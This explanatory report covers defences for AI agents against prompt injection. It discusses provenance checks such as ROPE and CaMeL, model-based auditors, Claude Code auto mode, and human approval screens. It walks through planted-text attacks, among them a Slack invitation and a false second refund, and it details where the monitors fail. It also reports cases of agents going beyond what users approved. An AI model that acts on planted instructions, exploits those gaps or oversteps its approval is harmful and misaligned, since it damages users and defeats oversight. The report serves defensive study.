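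When an agent lacks a permission it needs, it fails at its job and somebody complains, but an extra permission goes unnoticed until someone misuses it. This gives companies an everyday reason to grant too much. Beede found two agents with extra permissions in a test attack. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly observed that a mistake in access rules comes to light quickly if it refuses access, but may go unnoticed in normal use if it allows access. They therefore recommend that systems refuse access by default.

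NIST has begun work on guidance, but companies can't yet use it as a set of rules for an agent's permissions. In February 2026 it released a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little human supervision. It also proposes a project to adapt existing identity and access management systems.

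*Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* objects that an agent can prove its identity, stay within its permissions and still do harm. It recommends certifying how agents behave as well as controlling what they can access. The refund case supports this objection, but certification might not have caught that mistake either, because the agent behaved fairly carefully.

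## Checking each action before it runs

An onboarding agent has to keep its invitation tool, so even with narrow permissions it could invite the wrong person. To prevent that, the company has to check each invitation before it goes out.

A company can use a provenance check, which tests where an argument of a tool call came from. For example, the check could allow an invitation to someone the manager named and block one to someone who appears only on a stranger's web page. The company can also have a second language model or a person judge whether the agent should make the call.

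### How ROPE works

*ROPE*, the August 2026 paper that also tested Progent, describes a provenance check of the same name. It has four parts:

1. Before the agent does any work, a language model reads the tool descriptions and makes a table of the state-changing tools. For each tool, it lists the arguments that an attacker could use to do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each one a default rule about where its value may come from. The developers reviewed this table and then kept it fixed.
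2. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads it, along with the table and trusted facts about the user, such as their contacts. The router notes which sources the user named and changes any default rule that doesn't fit the task. It never sees what the agent reads later, so planted text can't influence it.
3. As the agent works, ordinary code labels each piece of text with its origin. The code relies on information the platform keeps, such as an email's verified sender, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
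4. Before each state-changing call, ordinary code compares every sensitive argument with its rule and blocks the call if any argument fails. Read-only calls always go ahead.

The main rules are:

| Rule | What it accepts | Where it is the default, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the user's request | A new password |
| SOURCED | Values in the request, or in text from an authenticated source the user named | The person to invite |
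| RECORD | Values in the request, or in the user's own protected records | The order to refund |
| EXPLICIT | Nothing, unless the router has approved a target that the request names | The person to remove |
| FREE | Anything | The wording of an email |

A value has to appear in an accepted text on its own rather than as part of a longer value, so a trusted email that mentions joann@firm.com doesn't make ann@firm.com acceptable. If an argument is a list of recipients, each one has to pass.

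The rules stay the same throughout a task, but the set of acceptable values grows as the agent reads more trusted text. ROPE also doesn't predict which tools the agent will need. The agent can therefore change its plan when it finds something unexpected, which was often impossible under Progent.

### The Slack invitation under ROPE

In the Slack case, the employee asked the agent to read a web page, and Fred's name and address came only from planted text. Under ROPE's default rule, the agent may invite only someone whose name appears in the request or in text from an authenticated source the employee named. The employee named the web page, but the platform can't verify who wrote each part of it, so ROPE treats the whole page as untrusted. ROPE would block the invitation and the call that adds Fred to the general channel. It would also block the removal, because the employee never asked the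 agent to remove anyone.

The attack would probably have ended even earlier, because ROPE counts the page reader as a state-changing tool and so checks web addresses too. The address of the attacker's second page came from planted text, so the agent couldn't have opened that page or seen the fake error. The agent could still have looked in Charlie's inbox, because ROPE doesn't restrict reading.

ROPE doesn't have to recognise any of the deceptions to do this, because Fred's name comes from the wrong place however convincing the invented policy or fake error is. The developers prove that rewording untrusted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value, and that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches an argument with an origin rule. Both proofs assume that the platform's labels are correct. The second also assumes that the protected records are sound and the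 table is complete.

A complete table is hard to make. ROPE's table for AgentDojo's Slack setting covers the name of the person invited but not their email address. Checking the name is enough to stop an invitation to Fred, but it gives less protection in the AgentDojo task where the user asks the agent to invite a colleague and look up her address on her website, because ROPE would not check the address. Adding the address would close this gap, but under the default rule ROPE would then also block the legitimate version of the task.

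### Results against staged attacks

AgentLAB's staged attacks never succeeded against agents protected by ROPE. Without a defence, their success rate on the three models tested ranged from 28.7% to 71.0%. An attacker can spread an attack over many steps, but the name or account number needed at the end still comes from planted text.

The protected agents completed 40.9% to 47.2% of their users' tasks under these attacks. Some other defences also stopped every attack on at least one model, but agents using them completed at most 35.4% of tasks.

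*ROPE* changes how AgentDojo scores one attack, in which the agent invites someone and then removes them. The original scoring counts the attack as a success if the agent tries to make both calls, even if a defence blocks them. *ROPE* counts only calls that ran, and applies this change to every defence. That is the fairer way to test a check on tool calls, but the 0% doesn't show that the agents recognised the deception.

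The 0% also does not apply to every kind of attack. When AgentDojo's attacker used a single planted command, 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks still succeeded against ROPE. Repeatedly rewriting the command after failures raised the success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

AgentDyn's less predictable tasks give a better idea of the cost. The attacks in this table are also single commands.

| Model | Completed, no defence | Completed, ROPE | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, ROPE |
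|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 36.7% | 49.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 45.0% | 37.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.7% | 21.7% | 50.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

ROPE reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 28 of 60 to 22, and Progent reduced it to four. *ROPE* emphasises that agents kept up to 84% of their normal completion rate. That figure is for GPT-4o, and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 59%.

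These results also depend on a good router. The developers used Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than any of the agents it was protecting. When they tried three cheaper routers with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 1.6% to 5.8% of the time because those routers relaxed the rules too often. When the developers barred the routers from relaxing any default rule, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed at most 18.3% of its tasks.

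### What ROPE misses and what it wrongly blocks

In the single-command tests, 51 attacks succeeded despite ROPE, and the developers examined them all. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to its user, which recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. ROPE checks only tool calls, so it could not block these replies. In 21, the harm was in the free text of a call to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had let outside content supply a sensitive argument, and the real value and the attacker's value came from the same source.

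ROPE also can't check whether the agent has a good reason to use a trusted value. Its default rule for refunds accepts any order number in the user's records, so a rule like this would have allowed the second payment in the refund case. The developers point out that the damage is limited because an attacker can only redirect the agent from one trusted value to another, but this is less reassuring if the attacker is the customer who receives the refund.

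Some tasks also fail when there is no attack. In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to get an electricity bill from a website and pay it, saying that the payment instructions are in the bill. The agent downloads the bill and tries to pay the account number printed on it. ROPE blocks the payment because the number appears nowhere else and it can't trace the file to the electricity company.

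Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, protected agents failed 215 of 411 honest tasks. ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of these failures, and most of the others would have failed without ROPE too. In 83 of the 96, ROPE blocked the call because, as with the electricity bill, the agent needed a value that it could find only in text an attacker might have written. The user could avoid this by putting the account number in the request. The electricity company could also sign its bills, if the user's software checked the signature.

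### CaMeL, an earlier design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, also tracks where data came from, but it restricts the agent much more. It turns the user's request into a program and records each value's source as the program runs. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL puts untrusted data into variables whose contents the planning model can't see. A separate, isolated model can process those contents, but tool outputs can't change the plan.

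In the Slack case, the program would read the page and report on it, and nothing on the page could add an invitation. But an agent that can't change its plan also can't follow a legitimate instruction it finds during the task. In *ROPE*'s tests, agents using CaMeL therefore completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models.

### Checks that rest on a model's judgment

The false refund would pass a provenance check because only the reason for it was false, and judging a reason usually takes a language model or a person.

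Liu and colleagues built an auditor that uses a language model to check each pending action against what the agent has done and read so far, and then allows or blocks the action. They tested the auditor on recordings of their staged attacks and of the same tasks without an attack.

| Agent | Auditor's model | Harmful actions caught | Other actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% |
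| Codex | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 67.9% | 14.0% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, the auditor caught about 86% of harmful actions, including the second refund, and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of harmless ones. It would have withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of the runs without an attack, often enough to be noticeable in everyday use. The auditor also has to read the attacker's text, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well it resists attacks aimed at it.

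Anthropic already uses a model to check actions in Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the tools return, so text planted there can't reach it directly. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

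In those 52 cases, the agent did more than its user had approved because it was trying to help, not because it was attacked. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

The check can work well when an action clearly exceeds the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. The refund case would probably be harder, because a model that can't see tool results would see only that the user asked for refunds and the agent is issuing one.

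### Supervised tools

A company can also have a person approve each sensitive action. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode. Its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that a person must approve a sensitive or critical action before a tool performs it. Companies choose the mode for each tool when they set it up, according to *Add tools and information to an AI agent*. An agent could therefore read tickets without approval but need it to assign a role.

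Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes a similar choice for an agent that handles support requests in Jira Service Management. An administrator decides whether the agent works autonomously or asks team members before it acts.

After its ServiceNow demonstration, AppOmni recommended supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email. It also warned about a system setting that overrides this choice. When the setting is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously. The setting is off by default, but a company that relies on supervised mode should check that it is still off.

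AppOmni expects supervision to reduce the risk drastically, but it didn't test how often an administrator would notice the attack. Someone sorting tickets would probably question a request to make a stranger an administrator. In AppOmni's main demonstration, though, the agent copied text into a ticket's description, and a request to approve that could easily look routine.

### What an approver needs to see

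In the Slack case, an approver could spot the problem by comparing the employee's request for a report on a web page with the agent's attempt to invite Fred. A false repair is harder to notice. An approval prompt for the second refund would look correct because the order, amount and payee it showed were all genuine.

To notice the mistake, the approver would need to know that the shop's records already listed this order as refunded, and that the only evidence of a bounced payment was a note attached to the response for a different refund. The agent's explanation wouldn't help much. The agent had treated the note as true, so it would probably have described the payment as replacing a failed refund, which is what the attacker wanted people to think.

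Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, propose four principles for approval screens that address much of this:

- Show the user's original instruction word for word.
- Show the exact action, taken from the software's records and not from the agent's description.
- State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones.
- Link each claim to its evidence, and make any missing evidence obvious.

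In a test of these ideas, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoices several steps earlier. The recipient was allowed and the file name looked ordinary, so the request alone gave no sign of a problem.

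Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

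Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to reduce harmful approvals further, but with only 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the best screen did no better than the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 with each. This is discouraging because staged attacks depend on such chains. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a diagram or a step-by-step explanation for these cases but haven't tested either. They also don't give separate results for false repairs.

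### How carefully people review requests

The volunteers in that study knew that reviewing was their job, and they made only 12 decisions. An employee who works with an agent every day may see hundreds of requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look more closely at plans than at permission requests.

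Anthropic also had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing poorly. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. But that doesn't easily explain why they got worse over a session, since the environment stayed the same. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

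People refused far more of the harmful actions in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Even with the plainest screen, they refused 45%. One likely reason is that half of the requests in that study were harmful, though the two studies also used different people and tasks. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when harmful requests are rare, as they would be in an ordinary workplace.

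Other research suggests that people stop paying attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

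In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed. Most participants were trying to finish a task and weren't looking for attacks, so the result is better evidence about general alertness than about approval screens. Li and colleagues also found that warnings worked best when they interrupted people's work and were easy to verify.

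### Asking less often

If people review requests badly after seeing many of them, a company can try to send them fewer. Kolluri and colleagues label data by its origin and use the labels to decide which actions need a person's approval. An action runs without approval if the agent chose it using only trusted information. In AgentDojo, this reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

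Their own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action that follows from it. If a trustworthy email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a planted item in the list won't get another chance to stop it. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would answer correctly, so their results don't show how often people would make this mistake.

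Automatic checks can also handle the clear cases. Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their approval screen as a gate that blocks forbidden actions without asking anyone. With one agent, the share of attacked runs that ended in a harmful action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. The gate also blocked any action for which it lacked evidence. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those actions to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

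That would suit the electricity bill. ROPE can't establish whether the account number belongs to the electricity company, but the user could compare it with the number on last month's bill. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, OpenAI either shows the user exactly what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.
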